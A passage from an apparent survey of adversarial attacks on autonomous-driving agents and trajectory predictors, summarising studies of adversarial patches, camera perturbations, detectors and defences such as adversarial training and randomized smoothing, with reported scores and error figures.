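The same kind of override can protect a car. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, November 2025) tested three driving agents that other teams had submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. An agent includes the network and everything between it and the controls. The researchers knew the networks' weights and placed printed-style patches in the simulated scene, some designed to stop the car and some to steer it off course.

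Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, and neither did one optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting.

Steering patches changed what the TCP and NEAT networks predicted, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents have a rule to steer towards the next GPS point on the route if the predicted path differs too much from it. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT held its course even without the rule, probably because the controller that turns a path into steering commands smoothed out the error. The team calculated that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

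A GPS rule is a defence against a false turn that doesn't require retraining. It doesn't prevent a false stop, because a stationary car still points in the right direction. It can also override a correct swerve around an obstacle, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out about the Bench2Drive controller. The tests covered only two places on the road and used attacks that were not adapted to these rules. An attacker who knew the threshold could aim for an error just below it.

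In February 2026, *AD²* gave less reassuring evidence about other components, because an unaffected second sensor did not protect either of the agents it tested. Transfuser and Interfuser both have a laser scanner as well as cameras, and Sahu and colleagues left the scanner alone. Continuous blur in the camera images still cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5.

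Interfuser also has a safety controller that restricts its actions, which seems to have prevented much of the damage from the other attacks. Under continuous ghost objects at the larger of two budgets, Interfuser scored 50 and Transfuser 5.4. Under the most severe coloured stripes, the scores were 60 and 0.26. But Interfuser was too cautious even without an attack, and made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

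Small differences between these scores mean little. All the tests used one route of 1,130 metres, and each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a single accident can lower the score by 40 points. Transfuser scored 100 when medium stripes appeared in every fourth frame but 21.6 when they appeared in only every eleventh. The drop under continuous blur is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

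*AD²*'s detector, which is meant to trigger a safe stop, classified every test image correctly. It was trained on the same three kinds of attack used in the test, and Sahu and colleagues assumed the attacker didn't know about it. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar or adaptive attack.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) studies closed-loop attacks on Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, two driving models that produce written reasoning as well as a path. The effect on safety differed between the models and between types of accident. The models often left the road even without an attack, and disturbing them further sometimes replaced one failure with another, so some attacks seemed to reduce off-road driving. The size of an error in the predicted path was a poor indicator of what the car then did.

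An attack's success rate can overstate its effect on driving. In *Off the Rails*, a patch of random texture had a 100% success rate against one planner on a recorded drive, yet the planner's collision rate did not change. Patches optimised for that drive succeeded against all four planners. When a single patch had to work across many drives, it lowered one planner's score by at most 3.3%, although digital attacks badly degraded the same planner's performance.

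Tests on real cars have so far been open-loop. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three undefended trajectory networks on an Audi Q8 at real junctions, without passing the outputs to the car's controls. The networks took as input 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, rather than images, and the attack could change each number by 0.05. PGD raised the error at the end of the predicted path from less than 0.1 metres to between 5.2 and 8.0 metres. The attack could also alter entries such as an object's type, which a real attacker might not be able to change by such small amounts.

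### Predicting where other cars will go

A planner also depends on predictions of other vehicles' paths, which an attacker can influence by driving oddly. The predictor estimates a car's path over the next few seconds from its recent positions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for changes of up to a metre in those positions that still left a path a real car could drive. These changes raised the average prediction error by 167%. In 62% of the attacks, the average deviation was more than half a lane, enough to make a car going straight appear to change lanes.

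One attack made the planner brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than normal driving software allows and risks a collision from behind. A defence that added random changes to the training data and smoothed the recorded paths halved the braking to 6 m/s². On average, it reduced the error under attack by 26% when the attacker knew about the smoothing, and raised the error without an attack by 11%. As with random shadows on signs, the random changes probably helped because there were few values to vary. The recorded path in these tests had only six positions, or 12 numbers.

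Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and because they expected it to generalise poorly to attackers with other goals. Cao, Xu and colleagues tried it later that year in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) and found that the usual version trains against weak attacks. Many predictors draw random numbers to offer several possible futures, and this randomness disturbs the gradients that the attack follows. The paper's method, RobustTraj, replaces the random draw with its most likely value while computing the attack.

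It also trains on clean paths alongside the attacked ones, penalises large changes in the network's internal features, and adds realistic new paths from a simple model of how a car moves. These are the average errors in metres for AgentFormer, a leading predictor at the time, counting only the best of five predicted paths. The researchers trained a separate defended network for each budget, so there are two clean errors:

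| Training | Clean | Attack, up to 0.5 m | Attack, up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.17 / 2.13 | 4.14 | 6.62 |
| Usual adversarial training | 2.52 / 2.56 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 / 1.95 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

The clean error rose by only 3% to 5%, a much better trade-off than UniAD or VAD achieved. In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, most of the robustness came from a stronger training attack, while the other additions mainly recovered accuracy lost on clean inputs. Under attacks of up to 0.5 metres, improving the training attack lowered the error from 5.44 to 3.88 metres. The other additions lowered it only slightly further, to 3.69 metres, but they cut the clean error from 2.61 to 2.14 metres.

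Cao and colleagues tested with 20 steps of PGD and checked that more steps made little difference. MA2T's evaluation lacks this check. For the errors in the table, their attack followed the same fixed path through the network as the attack used in training, instead of averaging the gradient over many random draws. The attacked car also did not have to obey the limits on speed and acceleration that Zhang and colleagues had imposed, so the table overstates both the danger from a real driver and the benefit of the defence. With those limits and a budget of one metre, the ordinary network's error was 3.34 metres instead of 8.57, and RobustTraj's was 2.21.

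A planner using the undefended AgentFormer collided in ten attacked scenarios, and it avoided all ten collisions when it used the RobustTraj version. Because the planner reacted to the predictions, this is closer to a closed-loop test than a comparison of recorded paths is, but the other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements and could not respond to the car. The test covered only scenarios where the undefended version had failed, so it can't rule out new failures in other scenarios.

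*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) built a vehicle model into the attack so that the paths it generated were drivable from the start. The attack raised prediction errors by more than 50% and could make a simulated car leave the road or hit another vehicle. Adversarial training reduced the effect. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, 2022) gave the network extra labels for driving behaviour during adversarial training. This reduced the impact of attacks by up to 73% and, unusually, also improved resistance to types of attack not used in training.

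Some recent work avoids adversarial training. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, applied randomised smoothing, the noisy-copies method already tried on stickered signs. It made several predictors more robust without reducing their ordinary accuracy, and it needed little extra computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, used smoothing to calculate a certified radius for pedestrian predictors. If a change to the input is no larger than this radius, the prediction provably stays within set bounds. The guarantee covers every attack up to that size, including attacks not yet devised, but does not extend to larger changes.
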